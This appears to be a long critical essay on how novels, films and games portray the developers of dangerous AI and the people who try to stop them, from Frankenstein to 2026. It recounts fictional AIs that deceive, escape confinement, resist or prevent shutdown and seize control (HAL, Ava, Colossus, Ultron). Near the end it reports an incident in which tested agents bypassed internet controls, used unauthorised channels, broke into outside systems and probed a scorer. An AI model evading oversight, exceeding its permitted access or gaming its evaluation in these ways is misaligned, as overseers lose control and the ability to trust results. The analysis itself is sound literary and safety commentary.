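# How Fiction Portrays the Developers of Dangerous AI and the Attempts to Stop Them

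## What are these stories, and what parts do they share?

In many stories about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), the person who builds the machine matters as much as the machine. This character has reasons for building it and keeps working while other people grow worried. Before the disaster, one of those people gets a chance to warn, argue, wreck the work, or sometimes kill. Novelists, film-makers, game studios and, in recent years, AI safety researchers have written versions of this plot. Their endings differ on whether anyone can talk a clever and ambitious person out of a project, and whether doing so would help.

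### The terms

The *developer* is the character, team or company that builds the AI in the story. A *real developer* is one that exists outside fiction. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work as well as a capable human. Older stories show such machines without using the term. A *superintelligence* far exceeds any human in nearly every field.

*Misalignment* is a gap between what an AI pursues and what its developers meant it to pursue. It can occur without malice. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), the developers build a defence computer to prevent war, and it does so by taking control of the world.

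An *intervention* is a character's attempt, before the catastrophe, to warn, persuade, redirect, sabotage or kill the developer, or to change the machine. The *intervener* is the character who makes it. The *turning point* is the moment when the catastrophe can still be averted. The author decides when that is, and the characters may misjudge it badly.

### Five questions for any such plot

1. Who intervenes? A colleague can walk into the laboratory. A stranger has to get past the door first, and then has to explain why the developer should listen.
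2. What do they know, and how can they prove it? The catastrophe has not happened yet, so the best evidence for it usually does not exist.
3. What do they ask for? "Be careful" costs the developer nothing. "Destroy your notes" may cost a life's work.
4. How long does the chance last? It can be years. In Apple TV's synopsis of *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2026), a man from the future has one night, and he must first recruit his helpers from the customers of a Los Angeles diner.
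5. What follows? This covers the outcome and also its cause, since a developer who stops may have stopped for some reason other than the warning.

### *Frankenstein*, worked through

*Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* (1818), by Mary Shelley, contains almost the whole plot, though it predates computers. The creature is made of flesh, not machinery, but it thinks, learns, speaks and pursues aims that its maker never chose. The link to later fiction is close enough that Isaac Asimov named the fear of robots turning on their makers "the Frankenstein complex".

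Victor Frankenstein, a student from Geneva, discovers how to give life to dead matter. He works for nearly two years, much of it alone, expecting a new species to bless him as its creator. When the eight-foot creature opens its eyes, he runs away. Everyone else it meets rejects it too. It kills Victor's young brother William, and a court executes a servant, Justine, for the crime. The creature then demands a female companion. Victor agrees, but destroys her half-finished. In revenge, the creature strangles Victor's friend Clerval and then, on Victor's wedding night, his bride Elizabeth. Victor chases it into the Arctic, where he is close to death when Robert Walton, an English explorer, takes him aboard his ship.

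Victor's own history contains two earlier chances to prevent the harm. At thirteen he picks up a book by Cornelius Agrippa, a Renaissance writer on magic. His father glances at the title page and calls it "sad trash". Victor later believes that if his father had explained how modern science had overtaken Agrippa, he might never have begun to pursue the ideas that ruined him. This belief conveniently shifts some of his guilt to his father, but the warning was a bad one, because his father gave no reasons and seems not to have read the book. The second chance comes when his father writes to ask what he is working on. Victor does not tell him, so nobody knows that he is robbing charnel houses and nobody can object.

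The other chance comes about three years after the first experiment, in a laboratory on a Scottish island, where Victor, the developer, decides to stop his own work on a second creature. He reasons that he did not know what dispositions the first creature would have, and does not know what the second will have. The first has sworn to leave human society, but the second has sworn nothing and may refuse "a compact made before her creation". The two may hate each other, which would leave the first angrier than before. Worst of all, they may have children, and their descendants might endanger the human species. Victor tears the second body apart while the first creature watches through the window.

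Victor's reasoning about risk holds up well. He refuses because he does not know what the second creature would want, not because he has proof that it would be wicked, and he gives heavy weight to an outcome that nobody could reverse. He never brings it to life, and the first creature kills his friend and his wife in revenge. On his deathbed he still defends the refusal, saying that his duty to humanity outweighed his duty to the creature he had made.

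Victor tells all this to Walton, who writes it down in letters to his sister. This outer story is the one to examine with the five questions. Walton resembles a developer in every way except that he makes no product. He is twenty-eight and has put an inherited fortune and six years of preparation into a voyage towards the North Pole. He hopes to benefit all mankind by finding a sea passage to the Pacific or the secret of magnetism. He also says openly that he preferred glory to a life of ease.

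*Who intervenes.* Victor can warn Walton with an authority no outside critic could match, because he did what he is warning against and it destroyed him. Walton also trusts him. He has been longing for a friend who would "approve or amend" his plans, and he soon loves Victor like a brother. But Walton's admiration grows as he listens, until he finds Victor "noble and godlike in ruin", and a man who wants to be great may hear a great man's fall as encouragement. Victor also undermines his warning before he tells his story, by suggesting several improvements to Walton's plan for the expedition, which Walton finds very useful.

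Later stories have often reused the ruined creator who returns as a witness. In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager has to bring the embittered programmer of a military computer out of retirement. A traveller from the future can also be the witness, even if he built nothing, because he too has lived through the disaster.

*What he knows and how he proves it.* Victor claims that his tale contains internal evidence of its truth. Walton writes that he was convinced less by Victor's assurances than by some letters by Felix and Safie, a couple in the creature's part of the story, and by having seen the creature. He and his crew had watched it through a telescope as it crossed the ice, before they met Victor.

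They show that the creature exists, but they don't establish what Victor wants to teach, that ambition ruins people in general and that this voyage should turn back. Once Walton believes the story, he tries to get the method out of Victor, who refuses and asks whether he is mad. Walton is still curious about how the creature was made, even after hearing the whole catastrophe. If anything in the novel keeps him from repeating the experiment, it is not Victor's moral but Victor's refusal to explain the method, which he had announced early in his tale.

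Victor asks for something different in nearly every scene. Early in his tale he tells Walton to learn from him "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge". At the end of it he wants Walton to kill the creature if they should meet. Then, on 5 September, with the ship locked in ice and several of the crew already dead of the cold, half a dozen sailors come to the cabin and demand that Walton promise to sail south if the ice opens. Victor rouses himself to argue against them. He reminds them that they had called the expedition glorious, says it was glorious because it was dangerous, and urges them to be steady and go home as heroes.

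Romantic Circles, a scholarly website on Romantic literature, reads the speech as ironic because the novel has by then associated the word "glorious" with very bad things. The irony is Shelley's, though; Victor is sincere, and his speech moves the sailors.

Victor's last advice is also inconsistent. He tells Walton to seek happiness in tranquillity and avoid ambition, even in science, but then says that although he has failed, "another may succeed". The editorial note *yet another may succeed* describes this as a complete self-contradiction and questions what another person would succeed at. If Victor means making life, his own example suggests that the next attempt could end in something worse. A second note at Romantic Circles observes that Victor tells his life story, corrects Walton's written version, and then rethinks it all while dying, so that a reader learns to doubt any single statement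 he makes. This does not make the facts of his story false, since Walton has the letters and has seen the creature, but it does leave Victor's advice contradictory.

The sailors, by contrast, ask for a single promise from Walton, their captain, who cannot sail without them. Everyone aboard would know at once if he broke it. The sailors ask while ice still traps the ship because they expect him to choose badly once he is free to choose.

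*How long the chance lasts.* Victor has about a week in August to tell his story undisturbed, to a listener who cannot leave. The sailors get their answer in two days. The passage south opens on 11 September, and from then on the ship could have gone whichever way the captain decided.

Walton turns back after hearing Victor's warning, but he never says that it changed his mind, and the dates on his letters suggest that it didn't. He has heard the whole story by 26 August. On 5 September, when the sailors make their demand, he notes that the idea of returning if the ice freed them had not yet occurred to him. The same day he writes, "I had rather die, than return shamefully". He gives in on 7 September and blames "cowardice and indecision" for the loss of his hopes. When Victor asks whether he is really going home, Walton answers that he cannot withstand the men's demands and will not lead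 them into danger against their will.

The crew's demand to go home is enough to explain Walton's retreat in the letters, though Victor's warning may have contributed. Walton asks himself whether he could "in justice" refuse the sailors, and he might have felt that concern less sharply if he had not listened to Victor for a week. But in March, months before they met, Walton had already assured his sister that he would do nothing rash when the safety of others was in his care. Shelley shows the sailors hearing encouragement from Victor, not a warning. While the ice holds the ship, he talks them out of their despair for a time, and when they ask to go home, he tells them to carry on.

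Walton does not carry out Victor's other request either. When the creature comes to the cabin after Victor's death, Walton remembers that he is supposed to kill it, but a mixture of curiosity and compassion stops him. Romantic Circles notes that this mixture is double-edged, because curiosity also led Walton to endanger his crew and blinded Victor to the consequences of his work. The creature says that it will burn itself at the northern edge of the world, so that nobody can learn from its remains how to make another. Then it leaps onto the ice and Walton loses sight of it in the dark. The novel ends there, so the world's safety depends on whether the creature, which Victor had told Walton not to trust, keeps its word.

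### From 1818 to 2026

Later authors changed the machine, the proof and the messenger, and worked in other forms besides the novel. The examples in the following chapters come from novels, short stories, plays, films, television series, games and *scenario fiction*, a dated, story-like account of how AI might develop, written to inform or persuade as well as entertain. Most are in English, so they are little evidence of how writers in other languages, such as Polish, Russian or Japanese, have handled the same plot.

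- 1818: *Frankenstein*, in which a maker abandons his creature and tells the story to an explorer.
- 1872: Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose people ban machinery for fear of what it may become.
- 1920: Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers kill most of humanity.
- 1947: Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", in which robots guard people from harm until people may do almost nothing.
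- 1961: Stanisław Lem's Polish story "Lymphater's Formula", in which a scientist finds that the mind he has built will make humans obsolete.
- 1966: *Colossus*, in which a defence computer imposes peace by force.
- 1968: Stanley Kubrick's film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer kills most of a crew that might switch it off.
- 1983: *WarGames*, in which a military computer comes close to starting a nuclear war.
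- 1991: James Cameron's film *Terminator 2*, in which visitors from the future lead to a confrontation with an engineer.
- 2011: the television series *Person of Interest*, whose hero built a surveillance AI for the American government and fears its misuse.
- 2014: Alex Garland's film *Ex Machina*, in which a rich inventor brings in a young programmer to test a robot that wants to escape.
- 2017: the game *Horizon Zero Dawn*, in which an industrialist loses control of his war machines and turns to a scientist who used to work for him.
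- 2025: *AI 2027*, a scenario by AI researchers and forecasters that splits into two endings at one decision.
- 2026: Gore Verbinski's film *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die*, whose heroes, in the account given by Inverse's *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die Ending Explained*, hide across the street from the boy who will invent a murderous AI.

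## What kinds of people does fiction make the developers?

Victor Frankenstein worked alone and in secret, with no employer or customers. Some developers in recent stories are still like him. Others run companies, sell to armies, or own the network where half the world gets its news. Anyone trying to stop a developer needs to know which kind they face, because a vain developer won't be moved by an argument that might persuade a frightened one.

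### Nathan Bateman, who plays god

In Alex Garland's *Ex Machina*, Nathan founded Blue Book, the leading search engine, and is rich enough to live and work on a mountain estate reachable only by helicopter. He invites Caleb, one of his programmers, to spend a week there, supposedly as the prize in a staff lottery. Nathan asks Caleb to talk to Ava, a robot with a woman's face and a visibly mechanical body, and judge whether she is conscious.

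Nathan is actually testing whether Ava can talk Caleb into letting her out. He used Caleb's search history to pick him as a lonely young man she might persuade, and he gives Caleb a reason to help by mentioning that he will wipe her memory at the end of the week. Ava causes power cuts, which she believes will blind Nathan's cameras, and uses them to warn Caleb that Nathan is a liar. Caleb gets Nathan drunk, takes his keycard and finds recordings of earlier robots, one of which smashes its own arms against a door. He plans to reprogram the locks to open during the next power cut. Nathan overhears the plan through a battery-powered camera and happily tells Caleb that Ava has passed, but Caleb had already changed the locks the day before. Ava walks out, and Kyoko, a robot whom Nathan keeps as a servant, stabs him. Ava stabs him again, covers herself in skin from the older models, leaves Caleb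 locked inside and takes his helicopter. In Garland's last scene, she stands in a city crowd.

Nathan wants to be the man who created a conscious machine. When Caleb asks why he built Ava, he finds the question odd, because he thinks anyone who could build her would. Caleb remarks early on that making a conscious machine belongs to the history of gods, and Nathan later retells this as if Caleb had called him a god. He already believes that AI may replace mankind, so warning him about it would tell him nothing new. He expects future machines to look back on humans as humans look at fossils, and he thinks their arrival was only a matter of time.

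Nathan overlooks a much smaller risk, that this robot might get past these locks this week. A good security engineer might have persuaded him where a moralist could not, but nobody tries either approach. Caleb intervenes to rescue the robot from Nathan, and this causes the disaster.

### Tony Stark, who wants everyone to be safe

Stark, the inventor who fights as Iron Man, is motivated by fear. In an earlier film, he saw an alien army beyond a hole in the sky. Near the start of Joss Whedon's *Avengers: Age of Ultron*, Wanda Maximoff, who can put visions into people's heads, shows him his friends lying dead because he did too little. He therefore wants to protect the whole world the way his armour protects him.

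Tony Stark has a plan for an automated global defence called Ultron, and a captured sceptre contains something like a working mind that he could use for it. His teammate Thor will take the sceptre away in three days, so Stark asks Bruce Banner, the team's other scientist, to help him build Ultron before then without telling anyone. Banner objects that an armoured world sounds like a cold one. Stark replies that there is no time for a public debate and that he doesn't want to hear again that man was not meant to meddle.

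Banner gives in. He and Stark try and fail, then go to a party while Stark's software assistant, JARVIS, continues the tests. Ultron wakes up with neither of them in the room. It has inherited the goal of peace, and after briefly looking at human history, it decides that humans are the obstacle. It builds an army and lifts a city into the sky, planning to drop it like a meteor.

Stark is the easiest of these developers to talk to, but he is still very hard to stop. He means well and has friends who would tell him the truth, but he knows what they would say, so he makes sure not to hear it until the work is done. Afterwards he still insists that he was right about the threat. Maximoff says that Ultron cannot tell saving the world from destroying it, and implies that it got this from Stark.

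Stark then takes the same risk again. After the team captures an artificial body that Ultron had ordered for itself, he wants to put JARVIS into it. Banner complains that he is caught in a time loop, but he helps. Their teammate Steve Rogers arrives with Maximoff and her brother to stop them by force, but Thor, who has had a vision of his own, brings the body to life with a bolt of lightning. The new being, Vision, is gentle and takes humanity's side. He helps destroy Ultron while the others evacuate the floating city and blow it apart.

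The interveners would have been right to stop Stark the first time and were wrong to try the second time, on much the same evidence. Stark at least knows JARVIS's temperament after years of working with it, whereas Victor did not know the temperament of either of his creatures. Even so, a viewer could reasonably conclude that a developer whose machine has tried to exterminate mankind should build a better one. In *Captain America: Civil War* (2016), meeting the mother of a young man who died in the city changes Stark's conduct, and he soon urges his friends to accept outside control.

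### Ted Faro and the engineer who left him

In *Horizon Zero Dawn*, the player learns about Ted Faro from recordings that the heroine, Aloy, finds in ruins a thousand years after his time. His company, Faro Automated Solutions, made its name in the mid-twenty-first century with robots, designed by Elisabet Sobeck, that cleaned up a damaged climate. When Faro turned the company towards military robots, Sobeck resigned and started her own firm.

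Faro loses his best engineer when Sobeck resigns, but he does not slow down. His new machines can build copies of themselves and, in an emergency, turn plants and animals into fuel. They have no back door, because customers want weapons that no enemy can hack. In the 2060s one swarm stops obeying orders. Faro sends for Sobeck, who works out that the machines will strip the planet of life in little more than a year and that nobody can break their encryption in time.

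Faro wants to save his company and his reputation as the man who saved the climate. He saw his product's features as selling points. It is hard to say how much he knew of the danger, but Sobeck, the person best able to explain it, had worked for him and quit. Once he loses control of the swarm, he needs her and can be persuaded. She makes him pay for her plan, which cannot save anyone then alive. She builds an AI called GAIA that will shut the swarm down after everyone is dead, and then bring back plants, animals and people. The authorities tell soldiers that the project is a secret weapon, and the soldiers die giving her time to finish it. Sobeck dies after going outside to seal a faulty door that would have led the swarm to GAIA.

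Faro, safe in a shelter, then decides that knowledge ruined the old world and would ruin the new one. Like Victor Frankenstein, he has learned that knowledge is dangerous, but he doesn't apply the lesson to himself. He erases the archive meant to educate the new humans and kills the project's surviving chief scientists, who might have restored it.

GAIA still restores the living world, though people grow up in it without history or science. Centuries later, an unexplained signal turns HADES, the part of GAIA meant to erase failed attempts, into an independent enemy that tries to wake the old swarm. GAIA creates Aloy, a clone of Sobeck, to stop HADES, and she succeeds. In the last scene, Aloy finds Sobeck's body on a bench at the family ranch.

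Sobeck is also a developer, and her machine is far more powerful than any of Faro's. Unlike him, she plans for her own mistakes and expects no benefit from the result. HADES was one of her precautions, though it turned out badly. The contrast between the two is so stark that it is easy to conclude, wrongly, that powerful machines are safe whenever the right person builds them.

### The friends in *Mountainhead*

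Nathan, Stark and Faro each lack a colleague of equal standing who could make them stop. In Jesse Armstrong's satire *Mountainhead* (2025), the developer has three friends much like him, and they make him worse.

Ven, the richest man in the world, has just given users of his social network new AI tools for making fake videos. The fakes set off massacres and bank runs in one country after another while he spends a weekend at a mountain house. Jeff owns an AI that can tell real footage from fake. Randall, an older investor, has incurable cancer and hopes that Ven's technology will let him upload his mind before he dies. Hugo, the host, is worth half a billion dollars and wants to be a billionaire like the others.

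Anyone who wanted to warn Ven could point to the proof on his own phone. His response is that early cinema audiences were frightened of a train on the screen, and that the cure was to show them more films. He also wonders aloud whether the other eight billion people are as real as he is. He wants Jeff's filter so that he can fix the harm without withdrawing the product. Jeff refuses to give it up, and Jeff's fortune grows as the violence spreads.

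Jeff should be the ideal person to stop Ven, since he is a friend and an expert who already has a working remedy. When he starts talking about removing Ven from his own company, the other three borrow a lot of philosophy to argue that the future of humanity requires them to kill Jeff. After bungling earlier attempts, they trap him in the sauna with petrol, and he saves himself by signing a deal for Jeff's company. By morning he and Ven are discussing business again. Ven could be persuaded only by an offer that left him more powerful than before, and Jeff makes that offer under threat of murder.

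### How typical are they?

Four characters are too few to show what is common. *Who Makes AI?* (Cave, Dihal and colleagues, 2023) examined 1,413 films that had earned a great deal of money or won prizes, and found AI in 142 of them, made between 1920 and 2020. It defined AI as autonomous technology, which includes the robot in *Metropolis* (1927) but not Frankenstein's creature. The titles came from lists in publications such as the *Guardian*, *Science* and *Wired UK*, according to Barker in *How do you picture AI scientists?*

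They found at least one AI scientist or engineer, on screen or only mentioned, in 86 of the 142 films, and 116 in all. Nine of the 116 (8%) are female: seven human women, one alien, and one emoji who runs a company in *The Emoji Movie* (2017). The earliest is Frau Farbissina in the first *Austin Powers* film (1997). In five of the nine films, the woman is a man's employee, wife or daughter.

Of the 116 figures, Cave and colleagues classed 38 as geniuses, 37 of them male, and 14 as child prodigies. Their model case is Stark, who designs a circuit board at four and later solves time travel in a night. A company makes the AI in 32 of the 86 films, and the military makes it in 10. In 19 films, a male creator builds a human-like machine to satisfy a longing for a dead relative, an ideal lover or a copy of himself. Cave and colleagues report this as 22% of the male engineers, but 19 is 22% of the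 86 films and about 18% of the 107 male figures.

They also compare films with the workplace: men held about 78% of AI jobs but 92% of the roles on screen. The workplace figure comes from a 2020 publication, so the comparison is between a century of films and the industry at one point in time. Since all nine female characters appear in films from 1997 or later, a comparison with recent films alone would probably show a narrower gap.

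The count covers only successful films, so it leaves out novels, series and games, and with them Faro and Sobeck. It ends before *Mountainhead* and *M3GAN* (2022), whose developer is a woman at a toy company, and before Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial*, in which Andrew Garfield plays Sam Altman, OpenAI's real-life head. It records who the developers are but not whether anyone tried to stop them.

### Older relatives

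Scholars were sorting fictional scientists into types long before they took an interest in AI. Haynes (2003), in *From alchemy to artificial intelligence*, found seven in Western literature:

- the evil alchemist
- the noble scientist who saves society
- the foolish scientist
- the inhuman researcher, who has no feeling for people
- the adventurer
- the mad, bad and dangerous scientist
- the helpless scientist, who cannot control what becomes of the work

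Good ones are in the minority, and in her later survey of literature and film they are all male, as Broks (2018) noted in a review.

Nathan is a mad, bad and dangerous scientist, and Stark is a noble scientist whose work has the same results. During her years with Faro, Sobeck comes close to the helpless type. Haynes (2015), in *Science and Literature. Are the Knowledge Wars Finally Over?*, treats this type as peculiar to the twentieth century. Helpless scientists mean well but lose control of their discoveries to a corporation, a government or an army. The loss of control is sometimes technical, and sometimes a manager overrules them.

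Faro does not fit the list because he is not really a scientist. In Haynes's scheme, he is the outside force that takes the scientist's work away. Recent AI stories have turned that force into an individual character and made him the developer. Something similar has happened in films about biotechnology. *Frankenstein 2.0*, a study of bioengineers on screen, found that they were portrayed as more entrepreneurial than academic in spirit.

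Haynes also argues in *Re-forming the Scientist* that a new kind of character has replaced the mad scientist since about 2000. The scientists in the novels she describes are people doing a job, with families and money worries. AI fiction has a few such characters, including Miles Dyson, the engineer in *Terminator 2*, but the four works above suggest that it has been slow to adopt them. The boy who invents the AI in *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* fits none of her types.

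The other large count, *Of power maniacs and unethical geniuses* (Weingart, Muhl and Pansegrau, 2003), examined 222 films about science and found that film-makers heighten the threat by having scientists work in secret, away from universities and colleagues. *Chemists and their Craft in Fiction Film* (Weingart, 2006) gives figures from the same films. About a fifth show science done secretly in private basements, and robotics is the most secretive field. In 51% of the films, the science conflicts with ethical values. Many of the scientists are benevolent, but that category includes the naive and those whose discoveries other people misuse.

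These numbers are rough. The team chose films partly by availability, students did most of the coding, and Weingart calls the results impressionistic. Still, the finding about secrecy fits the developers here very well. Nathan works at his estate and Stark works during his three days, and in both cases the people who might have objected find out when the machine is already running. A writer who wants a catastrophe has to keep sensible colleagues away from the developer, and a secret laboratory is an easy way to do that.

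### Is the lone genius a false picture?

Companies with large research staffs build the leading real AI systems, but the researchers behind the 2023 study complain that films hide this. In the University of Cambridge's account of the study, *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, they say that *Iron Man* and *Ex Machina* encourage people to think of AI as the product of lone male geniuses. Cave adds that Elon Musk and other technologists have deliberately modelled themselves on such characters.

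The study's numbers support "lone" better than "genius". About two thirds of the 116 figures are not geniuses. More than a third of the films have a company behind the machine, but the developers still rarely seem to have a team. Ten of the 116 figures are companies with no identifiable scientist, which leaves 106 characters for 86 films, or little more than one per film.

Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made the opposite complaint, that the familiar stories feature evil machines and "invisible programmers". The count supports this complaint too, since 56 of the 142 films neither show nor mention anyone who made the AI.

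*Ex Machina* presents Nathan as less of a lone genius than the film's reputation suggests. He trained Ava on the searches of Blue Book's users and on faces and voices that he took, without permission, from the world's mobile phones. He tells Caleb that the phone manufacturers knew and kept quiet because they were doing the same. His work therefore depended on a company, an industry and a few billion unpaid contributors, though Garland mentions them in only one conversation and never shows them.

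The defence of the single developer is that a play or film needs somebody who can make decisions and whom another character can address. Weingart argues that film-makers adapt science in general to the rules of drama because abstract work is hard to put into pictures. The need for a single person is even stronger in a plot about intervention. Caleb can get Nathan drunk and Sobeck can shout at Faro, but neither could confront a procurement process in the same way.

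This defence works better for a lone decision-maker than for a lone builder. Nobody builds a system like Ava alone, but a founder who controls his company can order a launch or call one off, so Faro and Ven are believable in that respect even where the engineering is absurd. A writer who wants realism could keep the single decision-maker and add the missing staff. This would also allow new plots, because any of the staff could object, leak information or resign.

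Stories with a single developer make a disaster look like the result of a flaw in his character. Toumey argues in *The Moral Character of Mad Scientists* that the main device of such stories is to place the evil of science in the scientist's personality, and that the scientists grow more amoral as film-makers adapt nineteenth-century books. But Haynes quotes the historian Spencer Weart, who thinks that many fears about science are really worries about a social system in which people have no control over the decisions. A story that ends with the death of one bad man leaves that system unchanged.

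It is uncertain how far this shapes what audiences believe, and Weingart admits that almost nothing is known about how films affect opinions of science. But a named culprit is probably better than none. After *Ex Machina* a viewer can say that Nathan should not have done it, whereas viewers of the 56 films without a maker have no one to blame. However, a named culprit also draws attention away from others involved. Most players of *Horizon Zero Dawn* come away hating Ted Faro, but far fewer will remember the Hartz-Timor Energy Combine, the customer whose swarm was the first to stop obeying.

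## What dangers do the stories dramatise, and what is the developer's part in them?

Nobody could stop Ted Faro's swarm, because he had sold it as unhackable. The developers in two earlier stories, "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus*, are better men who make much the same decision. They put their machines beyond human interference because they think people are the danger, and both later regret it.

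### An order carried out too well

Jack Williamson published "With Folded Hands" two years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Its hero, Underhill, sells clumsy household androids in the town of Two Rivers. Walking home, he finds a new shop with a small black robot in the window. In the version printed in Astounding Science Fiction (1947), the sign reads "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm". The robots, called humanoids, know this as the Prime Directive.

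The humanoids take over the town without violence. They offer every household a free trial and invite owners to sign over their property in exchange for service. The bank stops lending to Underhill, and one of his salesmen quits because his new humanoid says he no longer needs to work. When Underhill tells a humanoid that he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, it replies that this is impossible under the Prime Directive, which puts guarding people ahead of the obedience promised on the sign.

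The humanoids take guarding people to cover nearly everything. In *Perfect Servants*, Stoddard (2006) recounts that Underhill's wife Aurora may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces. She also may not drive in the country or read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations. If people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains. Early in the story Underhill whistles as he mends a screen door with a hammer and nails, a kind of happiness that the Prime Directive doesn't allow for.

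Aurora's sick old lodger, Sledge, is the developer. On his home planet, Wing IV, he had discovered a new physical force, which others used in a war that destroyed their world. He built the humanoids to protect humanity from itself. He expected people to try to misuse them too, so he made the Prime Directive impossible to alter. By the time he understood how miserable it made everyone, even he could not change it, and he has been on the run for nearly fifty years.

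Sledge and Underhill build a device to send a beam at Wing IV, where one central brain controls every humanoid, but it doesn't work. The humanoids take Sledge to hospital and operate, and he wakes up contented. According to Writing Atlas' *With Folded Hands*, they explain that a brain tumour had made him believe he was their creator. On the drive home, Underhill hurriedly assures the humanoid beside him that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation, and he sits with folded hands because there is nothing left for him to do.

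Sledge, the developer, knows the machine better than anyone and wants to stop it, but he fails because he designed it to resist people who wanted to change it. Underhill's last speech points to another flaw. If a machine operates on everyone who is unhappy, everyone will report being happy, so nobody can tell from those reports whether the machine is doing any good.

Williamson was replying to Isaac Asimov, whose robots may not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm, and must obey any order that does not conflict with that rule. In *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Stoddard argues that the humanoids follow the same basic principles, and that Williamson looked at Asimov's kindly robot from a different angle rather than returning to the older plot of the monstrous one. Asimov came close to Williamson's plot in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), where the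 computers that plan the world's economy make small errors that turn out to weaken a group of executives who oppose them. The computers have concluded that humanity is better off with them in charge, and Stoddard reads Asimov as agreeing.

### Control handed over for the sake of peace

In *Colossus*, Professor Charles Forbin builds a computer inside the Rocky Mountains to control the nuclear weapons of a future North American state. The President is glad to be rid of the burden. Forbin says he has doubts about giving a machine absolute military power, but he delivers one that nobody can switch off. In the film, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), it has its own reactor and a radioactive moat. Leaving out an off switch makes military sense, because an enemy could use one to sabotage the computer, and a frightened president could use it at the worst moment.

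Colossus soon reports that the Soviet Union has a similar system, Guardian, and asks for a link to it. Forbin agrees, since the request seems to fit its defence mission. The two machines begin with elementary mathematics and quickly move beyond what their makers can follow. When the two governments cut the link, each machine launches a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. The governments give in, but in the film one missile still gets through and destroys a Soviet town, which the authorities blame on a meteorite.

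Serious attempts to stop Colossus begin only after this. Forbin and Guardian's creator, Kupri, plan to disable the warheads slowly, under cover of routine maintenance. Soviet agents kill Kupri on the machines' orders. Colossus now watches Forbin constantly, so he pretends to have an affair with a colleague, Cleo Markham, who carries messages for him. Colossus detects the sabotage anyway. In the novel it sets off the tampered warhead in its silo and fires a Soviet missile at Los Angeles. When it tells Forbin that he will come to respect and even love it, he answers "Never!", and Jones ends the book with a less certain "Never?"

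Colossus gives the President what he wanted, an end to wars between states, but he had not thought about who would govern during the peace. Colossus rules largely through people, because it has no hands. Agents kill for it and governments move whole populations, because it will otherwise launch another missile. By then Forbin's ingenuity achieves very little. He could have made a difference before activation, when he had doubts and the President would listen to him, but he did not make an off switch a condition of finishing the work.

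### Conflicting instructions

HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, runs a spaceship bound for Jupiter. Two astronauts, Dave Bowman and Frank Poole, are awake, and three scientists are in hibernation. Officials have not told Bowman and Poole that they are following a signal sent by an alien object found on the Moon. HAL knows this and has orders to keep it from them.

HAL asks Bowman whether he has noticed anything strange about the mission. Moments later it reports a fault in the ship's antenna. The astronauts bring in the part and find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a small pod, out of HAL's hearing, and agree to disconnect HAL if it has made a mistake, but it reads their lips through the window. It kills Poole outside the ship, turns off the sleeping scientists' life support and refuses to let Bowman back in. Bowman enters through an emergency airlock and removes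 HAL's memory piece by piece while it pleads with him. He learns the purpose of the voyage only then, from a recorded briefing. He goes on alone to Jupiter, where an alien object carries him away, and he is reborn as a gigantic child floating in space.

Kubrick leaves HAL's motives open. *Forget Skynet* (Rojas, 2026) quotes an early screenplay by Kubrick and Arthur C. Clarke in which Mission Control blames a conflict between HAL's "truth programming and the instructions to lie". In the sequel, Peter Hyams's film *2010* (1984), HAL's developer, Dr Chandra, gives a fuller version of this explanation. He searches HAL's memory and finds that the National Security Council had ordered HAL to deceive the crew. HAL also had instructions to complete the mission alone if the crew were dead or disabled. Killing the crew would therefore have resolved the conflict, since HAL would have had nobody left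 to deceive.

Chandra did not give the fatal order and learns of it only years later. As far as the films show, his own mistake was building a machine that could not safely refuse an impossible instruction or ask for help with it. The mission's planners then put this machine in charge of the air supply.

Bowman and Poole respond sensibly to what they know, but their plan to disconnect HAL makes things worse. Knowing the secret might have saved them, because HAL could then have stopped lying. Near the end of *2010*, Chandra tests something like this. The crew need HAL to fire the old ship's engines so that they can escape in another ship, and HAL will probably be destroyed. The others want to hide this from HAL, but Chandra tells it the truth, and HAL thanks him and fires the engines.

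### The machine that hates people

Rojas sums up the popular image of dangerous AI as a machine that becomes conscious, decides that humans are the enemy and tries to wipe them out. Skynet is the usual example, but it attacks after frightened people try to shut it down. Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967) is a clearer example of a machine that hates humans.

In Harlan Ellison's "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", the United States, Russia and China each build an enormous underground computer to run a war that has become too complicated for people. One of the computers wakes up, absorbs the others and kills everyone except four men and a woman. It calls itself AM, and it hates its makers for giving it a mind with nothing to do but fight. It tortures the five survivors for 109 years. When they reach a store of tinned food, they have nothing to open the tins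 with, and one man attacks another. Ted, the narrator, realises that AM cannot bring back the dead, so he and Ellen kill the other three with spears of ice, and then he kills her. AM turns him into a soft, mouthless creature that can't harm itself.

No developer appears in Ellison's story. Three governments in effect decided together to create the AI, by each building larger machines because its enemies were doing so. Ellison is interested in what it is like to live at the mercy of something that hates you, so it hardly matters who commissioned the AI.

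### What researchers worry about now

AM is a poor guide to current research. Rojas cites the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who argues that a catastrophe doesn't need a machine with evil intentions. It could come from a very capable machine and people who cannot state completely and correctly what they want. Rojas's example is a passenger who asks an AI to get to the airport as quickly as possible. A human driver would know without being told not to run people over. Sledge's directive also omits what a human would take for granted, but on a much larger scale.

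In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its models when some of them got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. According to Rojas, they used unauthorised channels to communicate and broke into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. Some agents gave up on tasks they apparently could not solve, while others tried increasingly risky methods. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test's scorer worked. The agents' behaviour is closer to HAL's than to AM's, because the humans' controls were simply in the way of the task.

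The stories fit some of the researchers' main worries better than others:

- **Misalignment without malice.** "With Folded Hands" is the best match and HAL comes next. Neither machine wants to hurt anyone for its own sake.
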